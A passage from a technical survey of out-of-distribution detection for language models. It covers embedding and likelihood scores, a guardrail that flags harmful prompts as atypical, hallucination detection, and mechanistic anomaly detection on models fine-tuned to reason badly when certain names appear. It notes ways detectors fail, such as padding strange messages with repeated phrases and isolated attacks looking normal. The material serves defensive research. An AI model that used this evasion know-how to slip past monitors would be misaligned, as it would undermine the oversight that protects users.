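The choice of layer also matters. Uppaal and colleagues took the embedding from just before RoBERTa's classification layers. When they took it one layer later from a fine-tuned model, detection usually got slightly worse. In one test, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.945 to 0.927. The earlier layer also works without training the model to classify anything. Lang and colleagues describe a 2022 method that averages the token embeddings from every intermediate layer, which avoids having to choose one.

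### Nearest-neighbour, cosine and energy scores

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour score does not assume that familiar data form bell-shaped clouds. It scales every embedding $h(x)$ to length one and measures the distance from the new text to its $k$-th closest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ in the training data:

$$s_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad z(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}.$$

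A cosine score uses the angle between embeddings. One version subtracts the highest cosine similarity to any familiar text $z_i$ from one:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=1-\max_i z(x)^{\top}z_i.$$

For vectors of length one, the squared distance to the most similar familiar text is twice the cosine score, so with $k=1$ the two methods rank texts identically. If that text has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the cosine score is 0.1 and the distance is 0.45. At a similarity of 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. Uppaal and colleagues found that $k=1$ worked best in all their tests. For fine-tuned models, performance dropped once $k$ exceeded the number of training texts per class, because even a familiar text then had its $k$-th neighbour in another class.

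The energy score uses a classifier's logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ but skips the step that turns them into probabilities:

$$s_{\mathrm{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}.$$

The energy score reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy score of −2.41. Adding 10 to each logit lowers the score to −12.41, which indicates more familiar text, but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

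Liu and colleagues adapted the softmax and energy scores to LLaMA by having the model write the name of the class. They kept only the logit for the first token of each name, such as "posi" for "positive". If two names started with the same token, they renamed one of the classes. The scores were poor before fine-tuning, when the model often failed to write a class name. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, the softmax score had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.62, depending on model size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model reached 0.96 with softmax and 0.97 with energy.

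### Image methods on news headlines

Baran and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort headlines into seven news categories, then compared eight methods for detecting unfamiliar text. The nearest-neighbour score did best on every unfamiliar dataset in this experiment, with an AUROC of 0.80 on headlines from ten other categories, 0.93 on tweets about similar topics, and 0.96 to 1.00 on three sets of reviews. Softmax confidence scored 0.74 on the other headlines and 0.75 on the tweets.

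Some image methods did not transfer to text. DICE, which discards the less important weights of the classification layer, scored only 0.58 on the other headlines. A method that compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class scored 0.54 on the tweets. Baran and colleagues used the original papers' recommended settings, so tuning for text might have improved these results.

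They also made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a familiar category. A person would notice the problem at once, but the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of only 0.68 and softmax confidence 0.59. The fine-tuned model's embeddings evidently depended more on which words appeared than on their order, so a detector of this kind may fail to flag garbled text if the vocabulary is familiar.

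### Changes of topic and changes of style

The energy score detected unfamiliar text better than softmax confidence when the topic changed, but not when only the style or source did. Baran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.96 for energy and 0.92 for softmax when a classifier trained on newsgroup posts about computers was tested on posts about politics. When a classifier trained on film reviews was tested on business reviews, energy scored 0.75 and softmax 0.76. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.97 in both cases.

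*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tests the prediction that a classifier's confidence misses background shifts while a likelihood score detects them. The researchers fine-tuned two models of similar size on the same familiar data. They used softmax confidence as the score for RoBERTa, a classifier, and perplexity for GPT-2, an early text generator.

The experiments covered 14 pairs of datasets. Softmax confidence did better than perplexity on both pairs that introduced new classes. When five news categories were familiar and 36 others were unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.60 for perplexity. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift. On the pair of film reviews and business reviews, its AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.58 for softmax confidence.

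Two pairs are weak evidence about semantic shift, but a more controlled experiment gave a similar result. As the researchers moved more news categories from the familiar to the unfamiliar side, softmax confidence separated the two better. Perplexity separated them better when the researchers instead attached increasingly long passages of unrelated text to film reviews.

Perplexity and softmax confidence both failed on texts written to expose the weaknesses of language models. In one test, the familiar inputs were pairs of sentences, and the altered inputs had "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing (0.50), because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Softmax confidence scored 0.52. A simple classifier based on word counts, trained with examples of the altered pairs, separated them perfectly from the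 familiar ones. An attacker could pad a strange message with repeated phrases until its perplexity looks normal.

### Detection without fine-tuning

In 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on the familiar texts and built the detector from that model. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning helped. They computed embeddings with RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, using the newsgroup posts as familiar text and seven other datasets as unfamiliar text. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.99 on film reviews and 1.00 on the other six datasets. When they fine-tuned the model, using three methods, the AUROC fell to between 0.92 and 0.98.

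The difference was larger at a fixed threshold. One of the unfamiliar datasets was RTE, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. With each model's threshold set to accept 95% of newsgroup posts, the best of the three fine-tuned models missed 24.8% of the RTE texts, while the original model missed none.

Uppaal and colleagues explained the result by plotting the embeddings. The original model placed each dataset in its own cluster. Fine-tuning split the newsgroup cluster into one per topic, and unfamiliar texts fell between them. Longer training made detection worse. With one of the methods, the AUROC on RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten.

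The original model cannot sort posts by topic, so an operator who wants to sort posts and detect unfamiliar text has to compromise or run two models. Training only the final layer leaves the embeddings intact, but it reached 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for training the whole network. Liu and colleagues found that training LLaMA to write the class name harmed detection less than adding a classification layer and training that.

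They also confirmed that larger models could detect far-OOD texts without fine-tuning. They tested four versions of LLaMA, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using either newsgroup posts or sentences from film reviews as the familiar data. The Mahalanobis and cosine scores had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every case. The cosine score still reached 0.99 with only one example per newsgroup topic and a model fine-tuned on those same examples. The Mahalanobis score fell to 0.50, because one example per class doesn't show how much the class varies.

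Liu and colleagues attributed the success of the cosine score to the way LLaMA spreads out its embeddings. On a set of requests to a digital assistant, two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in LLaMA and 0.999 in RoBERTa. But this cannot be the full explanation, because RoBERTa's embeddings also gave a cosine AUROC of 0.998 when newsgroup posts were the familiar data. A detector needs only the order of the similarities to be right, even if the differences between them are tiny.

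### Why far-OOD results say little about near OOD

The same RoBERTa model that detected other datasets almost perfectly did badly on new topics from a familiar source. When Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news articles into familiar and unfamiliar categories, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.82. Fine-tuning helped here, raising them to 0.88 and 0.93. Before fine-tuning, the model had put all the news into a single cluster, so it was easy to tell news from film reviews but hard to tell one kind of news from another.

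Far-OOD tests can also be easy for reasons unrelated to meaning. Newsgroup posts are often paired with SST-2, a set of single-sentence film review excerpts, and the posts are much longer. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) scored this pair by the total likelihood of each text. The AUROC was 0.008, because long texts have low total likelihoods whatever they are about. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.992, so a rule that flags short texts as out-of-distribution would probably do almost as well as the published detectors. Those detectors may well respond to content, but we can't tell from their results on this pair.

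Dialogue systems provide harder tests. CLINC150 contains requests with 150 intents in areas such as banking and travel. Liu and colleagues treated half of the banking intents as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar, so a request to transfer money might be familiar and a question about an account balance unfamiliar. Without fine-tuning, the cosine score had an AUROC of 0.89 with the smallest LLaMA model and 0.96 with the largest. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the smallest model missed 59% of the unfamiliar ones and the largest missed 20%. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar intents raised its AUROC to 0.96 as well. Some mistakes remained between very close meanings, such as the balance on a bill and the balance in a bank account.

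These results date from 2023 and come from models far weaker than current ones. Later work has improved detection of near-OOD texts but has not made it reliable. In Balachandran's 2026 experiments, detectors did little better than guessing on the Apple hardware newsgroup, which came from the same collection that had given near-perfect results in far-OOD tests. Researchers could also ask a language model directly whether a text is unfamiliar. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that researchers were using such prompts to look for anomalies in computer logs and time series, but rarely for out-of-distribution inputs.

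### Comparing two language models

Perplexity mixes up two properties of a text, how unfamiliar its subject is and how hard it would be for any model to predict. Comparing two models can separate them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model that had been fine-tuned on the familiar texts and the base model from which it came. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a text:

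$$s_{\mathrm{LR}}(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x).$$

This is the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar likelihood that Zhang and Wischik recommended, with the base model as a proxy for the unfamiliar distribution. The reasoning is that unfamiliar messages will usually still be ordinary language, and the base model has learned from a very wide range of ordinary language.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its maintenance manuals. It then receives a plain sentence about the weather and a technical sentence about a pump. The table gives invented log-probabilities per token:

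| Sentence | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Perplexity (fine-tuned) | Ratio score per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain, off-topic | −2.0 | −2.0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Technical, on-topic | −2.5 | −4.0 | 12.2 | −1.5 |

Perplexity wrongly scores the technical sentence higher than the one about the weather because technical vocabulary is hard to predict. The ratio ranks them correctly because fine-tuning made each token of the technical sentence about 4.5 times as probable but did not make the weather sentence any more probable.

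With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.00 on three datasets paired with newsgroup posts. Length may have contributed here too, because the score adds up the differences over all tokens. A long familiar post can therefore reach a very low total, while a short unfamiliar sentence stays near zero.

#### Results on out-of-scope requests

The tests on requests to dialogue systems are more informative because the familiar and unfamiliar texts have similar forms. Zhang and colleagues used CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, a collection with only seven intents and no out-of-scope requests. Researchers using SNIPS therefore hold out some of the intents as the unfamiliar text. They do not always hold out the same ones, so Zhang and colleagues had to rerun earlier methods to make the results comparable.

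The ratio's AUROC was 0.99 on ROSTD and SNIPS and 0.92 on CLINC150. Plain likelihood scored 0.96 on ROSTD, 0.91 on SNIPS and 0.82 on CLINC150. An earlier study had found the ratio weaker than another method when both models were versions of GPT-2, but with Llama 2 the ratio outperformed that method on all three datasets.

A Mahalanobis detector that used the intent labels did much better on CLINC150, with an AUROC of 0.98. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the 150 labelled intents contain a lot of information that the ratio ignores. A developer who already has intent labels therefore has good reason to use them. The ratio suits a company that has many documents of its own but no labels.

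Developers can also train a detector on artificial out-of-scope examples. Lang and colleagues describe one approach, which mixes the embeddings of two requests with different intents to produce a point that belongs to neither. Developers then do not have to write unfamiliar requests by hand, but the detector may still miss real requests that do not resemble the mixtures.

#### Where the ratio fails

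The ratio works less well when unfamiliar texts aren't normal language. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are improbable under both models, so the ratio cancels out much of the evidence that the messages are unfamiliar. On one collection of text messages, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 for the ratio and 0.96 for plain likelihood. On a collection of Enron emails, the ratio scored 0.99 and plain likelihood 0.72. When they fine-tuned the second model on examples of spam, the ratio's AUROC on text messages rose to 1.00, but this requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar message to expect.

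The ratio also failed on many short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, with mathematics questions as the familiar data and general yes-or-no questions as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.13. They attribute the failure to short questions containing too little information. A lack of information would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but 0.13 means that the ratio usually ranked mathematics questions as less familiar than general ones. Operators should therefore test the ratio on realistic questions before relying on it, even if it works well on longer documents.

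### Treating harmful prompts as unusual

Most guardrails learn from examples of harmful prompts and may miss new kinds of attack. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a method that learns only from acceptable prompts and flags anything that differs too much from them. T3 applies the idea of a typical set to embeddings, assuming that ordinary requests occupy a limited region and harmful ones fall outside it.

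T3 uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. Three separate models convert each prompt into an embedding. For each model, T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. It records whether this ball contains any safe prompts and what share of them it contains.

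Four measurements from each of three models give twelve numbers per prompt. A final model learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tried two kinds, a mixture of Gaussian distributions and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the familiar data.

Half of T3's measurements depend on the other prompts in the test. If many similar attacks arrive together, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and unlikely to contain a safe prompt. A single attack among ordinary requests would have a larger ball and might look more normal. Results from a test with many similar attacks could therefore overstate how well T3 would detect an isolated one.

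The table compares the version that uses the one-class support vector machine with PolyGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. FPR95 is the share of safe prompts flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones.

| Harmful texts | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR95 | PolyGuard AUROC | PolyGuard FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2% | 0.78 | 53% |
| Civil Comments | 0.97 | 17% | 0.79 | 54% |
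| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17% | 0.87 | 67% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 45% | 0.79 | 72% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59% | 0.86 | 65% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 68% | 0.85 | 78% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88% | 0.81 | 73% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88% | 0.80 | 87% |

T3's best results were on OffensEval and Civil Comments, which contain offensive posts and comments from the internet. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval compared with the best alternative, but that alternative was a classifier that wrongly flagged 75% of safe prompts. The reduction is about 26-fold compared with Perspective API, a commercial service they also tested, which flagged 52%. On Civil Comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3.

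#### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to T3 is that how unusual a prompt is doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful. A chemist's question about a rare compound may resemble nothing in the safe collection, while a request for help with stalking someone can use everyday words. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for prompts full of strange symbols or elaborate role-play, but not for dangerous requests made in plain language.

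The weakest results in the table fit this objection. XSTest includes harmless and harmful requests with similar wording, and T3 scored little better than guessing on it. T3 did better on attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, with an AUROC of 0.98. So it can catch some harmful prompts that look innocent to a person, although these attacks may share recognisable phrasing.

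The strongest results may partly reflect differences in style. The safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant, whereas several of the harmful collections are social media posts. A detector that only separated posts from instructions would score well on those collections. The same problem affects a test on harmful code requests, where T3 reached an AUROC of 0.995 or higher with general prompts as the safe data. Testing T3 on harmless posts and harmless code requests would show whether it detects harm or the kind of text.

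OR-Bench comes closer to such a test, since it contains harmless prompts that safety filters often block. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the version of T3 with Gaussian distributions wrongly flagged 22% of safe ones. PolyGuard flagged 53%, but Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 15%.

T3 also depends on the quality of its safe examples. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers from which people had chosen the better one, treating the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. Many of the chosen answers contained profanity, and the two answers in a pair often differed by only a few words. Ganguly and colleagues suggest handling such borderline cases with an additional model that reasons about the user's intent, and using T3 to catch clearly unusual prompts.

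## Detecting unfamiliarity in models that generate text

A detector that checks only the prompt may miss further evidence in the model's answer that the input was unfamiliar. The obvious substitute for a classifier's confidence is the answer's perplexity, which combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

Perplexity can be high for a good answer, because many wordings may be correct, and low for a bad one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. On CNN articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Each word of a stock sentence is easy to predict from the words before it, so a useless summary like this can have low perplexity.

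### Embeddings of the input and the output

Ren and colleagues proposed scoring embeddings instead. They used encoder-decoder models, in which one network processes the whole input and a second generates the output. Most large language models now have only a decoder, so these results are mainly of historical interest, although researchers still test new detectors on the same datasets.

The method first turns each text into a single vector. It averages the encoder's final embeddings over all input tokens, and the decoder's over all output tokens. It then computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors over the training data, separately for inputs and outputs. The Mahalanobis distance from that mean could already serve as a score. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured from the mean $\mu_0$ of a broad background collection with covariance $\Sigma_0$:

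$$s_{\mathrm{RMD}}(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Suppose an oddly written BBC article has a distance of 120 from the training data and 150 from the background, while a recipe has distances of 110 and 80. The article looks less familiar if we use only the distance from the training data. Subtracting the background distance gives −30 for the article and 30 for the recipe, which correctly ranks the recipe as less familiar. The subtraction works like the ratio between two language models' likelihoods, because a squared Mahalanobis distance is, apart from constants, twice the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian.

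For the summariser, the background was a large collection of web pages. The output statistics for the training data came from the dataset's reference summaries, and those for the background came from summaries the model wrote of the web pages. This avoids the need to collect reference summaries for the web pages. The model's summaries may also contain the flaws that appear on unfamiliar text, which would sharpen the contrast with the training data. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart.

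The table gives the AUROC for three sources of unfamiliar text.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Classifier, output | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

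Perplexity did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are the closest to BBC news. It also did badly for a model that translated English into French, with an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine unfamiliar datasets. The relative distance of the input scored at least 0.80 on eight of them, but only 0.39 on the ninth, a collection of legal texts. These texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did.

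The finding on perplexity is better supported for summaries than for translations. *AP-OOD* repeated both experiments with a newly trained translation model and got similar results for summaries but very different ones for translations. On texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91, where Ren and colleagues had measured 0.34. The paper suggests that perplexity suits translation because a source sentence has few valid translations. That could explain why perplexity did better on translations than on summaries in the new experiment, but not why it did worse in the earlier one. The new model was trained for 100,000 steps and the old one for two million, so the result may depend on details of training.

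### Selective generation

Selective generation withholds an answer only when a score predicts that its quality is low, because refusing every unfamiliar input would discard many good answers. Ren and colleagues paid workers to rate summaries from 1 to 5, then measured how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the ranking from the workers' ratings. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

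Perplexity's correlation with summary quality (τ) was 0.26 on BBC articles but only 0.07 on casual dialogues. For the relative distance of the output, τ was only 0.05 among BBC articles but 0.39 when the researchers pooled four sources. The distance could be used to identify which sources the model handled badly, but not which BBC articles it summarised badly.

To combine the two scores, the researchers converted each to a percentile rank and added the ranks. A summary with a higher perplexity than 40% of the others and a higher relative distance than 90% would score 130. On the pooled data the sum had a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for perplexity alone. The operator then withholds the answers with the highest sums. As the share withheld grew, this removed summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and almost no summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until the share passed 30%.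 At almost every share, the remaining summaries were better on average than with either score alone.

Most of this gain came from telling sources apart. On BBC articles alone, the combined score had a τ of 0.25, no better than perplexity. A separate model that checked whether each summary followed from its article reached 0.34 on the same articles, although it takes more compute to run. Selective generation with the combined score therefore makes the most sense for an operator who expects a mixture of sources.

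### Replacing the average over tokens

Averaging token embeddings can hide what is unusual about a text. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average cannot tell them apart.

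The proposed method, also called AP-OOD, uses attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. It learns $M$ vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$ and gives more weight to tokens whose embeddings $z_s$ point in the direction of $w_j$. Apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking, the basic version of the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{AP}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(w_j^{\top}\bar z_j-w_j^{\top}\mu_j\big)^2,\qquad \bar z_j=\sum_s\frac{e^{\beta w_j^{\top}z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta w_j^{\top}z_r}}\,z_s.$$

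Here $\mu_j$ is the same kind of weighted average taken over every token in the training data, and β controls how uneven the weights are. When β = 0, all tokens count equally and, given enough vectors, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

In the two-token example with a single vector $w=(1,1)$ and β = 1, the product $w^{\top}z$ is 2 for one token of the familiar text and −2 for the other. The weights strongly favour the first, so the pooled value is 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text give 0, so its pooled value is 0. The training data also pool to 1.93, so the familiar text scores 0 and the unfamiliar one scores 3.7.

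Training adjusts the vectors so that familiar texts score low, and a penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero. The language model does not change. An operator can also supply examples of other text, and training raises their scores.

On the BBC summarisation task, the researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar articles and measured how many unfamiliar texts it also accepted. AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of texts across four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 39.7% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance of the input and 27.8% for the best of the other methods. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD accepted 13%, compared with 92% for the Mahalanobis distance.

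Those versions did not train on unfamiliar text, though the researchers used some web text to choose AP-OOD's settings. After training on 10,000 web texts, AP-OOD missed 0.1% of unfamiliar texts, and the simple classifier from 2022 missed only 1.0%, even though it used plain averages. Training on web texts therefore helped more on this task than the better pooling did.

In translation, the best version of AP-OOD without background examples still let through 70% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77% for perplexity and 84% for the Mahalanobis distance of the output. The researchers also tested Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters, on material such as tweets and clinical notes. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for perplexity, but it let through 56% of the unfamiliar texts. The researchers could seldom trace a high score to particular words by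 looking at which tokens received the most weight, so an operator would learn little about what caused an alarm.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Studies of text generation often do not distinguish between an unfamiliar prompt, an uncertain model, and a wrong answer. These often occur together, but any one can occur without the other two.

| Example | Unfamiliar prompt? | Uncertain model? | Wrong answer? |
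|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a popular misconception every time | No | No | Yes |
| A model suggests names for a kitten | No | Yes | No |
| A model trained on news translates a legal text well | Yes | No | No |
| A coding model invents a function in a private library | Yes | No | Yes |

The third row resembles the legal texts in the translation experiment. The detectors failed to flag those texts, but the model translated them better than the other unfamiliar collections, so a refusal would have deprived the user of a good translation. A request for kitten names has many acceptable answers, and asking a person for help would not reduce the number. The last row is the dangerous case for a detector that relies on uncertainty, because the model may assign a high probability to every token of the invented call.

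Plaut suggests measuring uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity when the training data are secret. The table shows what a detector can miss if it does this. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens, but existing experiments on uncertainty mostly test whether it predicts wrong answers, not unfamiliar prompts.

### Answer probabilities in chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used multiple-choice questions to avoid the problem of multiple wordings. They asked 14 chat models to reply with a letter and recorded the probability of that letter. They took the questions from five public datasets and worded the instructions in two ways.

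The probabilities were consistently too high. More accurate models were not clearly better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model that gave every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two perfectly.

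The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by their probabilities was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate of the 14 models, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Across all the models, AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. These results show that probabilities can reveal likely errors, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar prompts because the questions were ordinary test questions about science, common sense and similar subjects.

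Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost one or two points. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to choose a threshold for abstaining that substantially improved the scores.

Plaut later compared chat models with base models, which have had only pretraining. Base models' probabilities are well calibrated and become more so as the models improve. He concludes that post-training distorts information about uncertainty but does not erase it.

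### Semantic entropy

Open-ended answers need a measure of uncertainty that ignores differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023. The method samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

$$s_{\mathrm{SE}}=-\sum_{g}p(g)\log p(g),$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of group $g$. In a simple version, $p(g)$ is the share of samples that fall in the group. If three of four answers name Paris in different words and one names Lyon, the score is 0.56. If all four name Paris, it is zero, however varied their wording.

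Semantic entropy is also zero when all four answers express the same misconception. It is high for the kitten names because the suggestions differ in meaning as well as wording. It therefore measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Whether that variation predicts errors depends on the model and the task.

There is some reason to expect that, for base models, the share of samples that agree on an answer will roughly match its chance of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that these models' confidence is well calibrated over meanings in open-ended question answering, even though they were trained only to predict the next token. According to the paper's theory, models should be calibrated when they can easily predict, before they start writing, how their answers will divide among meanings. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration,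 and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. Most deployed assistants have had such tuning, and many reason step by step.

### Using image scores to find wrong answers

Each step of text generation is a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) used this to adapt two detectors from image work. The final layer of a language model has a weight vector $w_c$ for each token $c$, and it computes the token's logit from that vector and the current embedding $z$. The first detector, NCI, measures how closely $z$ aligns with the top token's weight vector. The second, fDBD, measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token became the most likely.

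That distance is approximately the gap between the two tokens' logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the logits differ by 2 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 4, the distance is 0.5. A small distance means a slight change in the embedding would change the next token.

Liu and colleagues made three changes to suit language models:

- **Training average.** Both detectors need the average embedding of the training data, which is impractical to compute for a language model. The researchers replaced it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, which they can calculate from the final layer alone. For one Llama model this gave NCI an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 when they estimated the average from a sample of questions.
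- **Vocabulary.** Most tokens are absurd continuations, and their distances add noise. The researchers averaged fDBD over only the $k$ most likely alternatives. The choice mattered little, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the best $k$ and 0.68 for the full vocabulary.
- **Whole answers.** They averaged the scores over all steps of the answer. This also worked when the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the token it wrote was not always the most likely one.

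The main tests used CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA. The models wrote short chains of reasoning before their final answers. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares several sampled answers, looks for contradictions between them.

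| Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| NCI | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| fDBD | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The adapted image scores did best, and they added less than 3% to the time per token in a test on a smaller model. Semantic entropy needs several complete answers, and correct chains of reasoning can differ so much that they are hard to group by meaning. The comparison was not entirely fair to semantic entropy, because the researchers drew only three samples per question. Drawing up to ten samples barely helped SelfCheckGPT, but the researchers did not report the same test for semantic entropy.

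With an AUROC of 0.77, the score still ranks a right answer as more suspect than a wrong one in almost a quarter of comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on factual answers of only a few tokens. Averaging may cause problems on long answers, because one doubtful step among a thousand confident ones hardly changes the mean.

Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to mean any incorrect answer, so a multiplication mistake counts even if the model has trained on thousands of similar problems. Their experiments show that scores designed to detect unfamiliar images can help find errors in text, but do not test whether the scores rise when a prompt comes from an unfamiliar source.

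### Flagging unusual internal activity

A model can also produce a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which researchers trace to a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, looks for such cases in the model's internal activity. The detector learns the usual pattern of activity from trusted examples and flags departures from it. Nobody has to specify in advance what will trigger the abnormal behaviour or explain how the model works.

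In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models with a known fault. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice. If it contained a name from another group, such as Bob, they learned to use a faulty rule of thumb that was sometimes right.

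The researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Because all the test questions were unlike the trusted ones, a good detector had to ignore the change in difficulty and respond only to the faulty reasoning. When every prompt said either "Alice" or "Bob", a detector could succeed by recognising a name. Adding more names made detection harder or no easier on all but one task.

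Johnston and colleagues tested detectors that used many kinds of internal evidence, including the model's embeddings and estimates of how much the answer would change if part of the internal activity were different. The best average AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Both figures come from a method that could also analyse the unlabelled test data, which would suit a review of past logs. Detectors that have to catch the first abnormal case cannot do this, and they did somewhat worse.

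No detector worked on every task. With Llama, average results on subjects other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Combining methods would probably not help much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A probe for misconceptions was based on one that had worked well on models with planted deceptive behaviour, but it separated the two groups much less well here.

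The best detector also worked when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, which is encouraging because checking the answers could not have revealed the fault. On those questions its AUROC was 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues consider the methods potentially useful where mistakes do little harm, but not ready for high-stakes use.

### Small models and closed models

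Most of these tests use models far smaller and weaker than the best current ones. The only decoder-only model in the AP-OOD experiments has 160 million parameters, and the two quirky models have 7 and 8 billion. The largest model Liu and colleagues tested has 32 billion. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the study of answer probabilities, dates from 2023.

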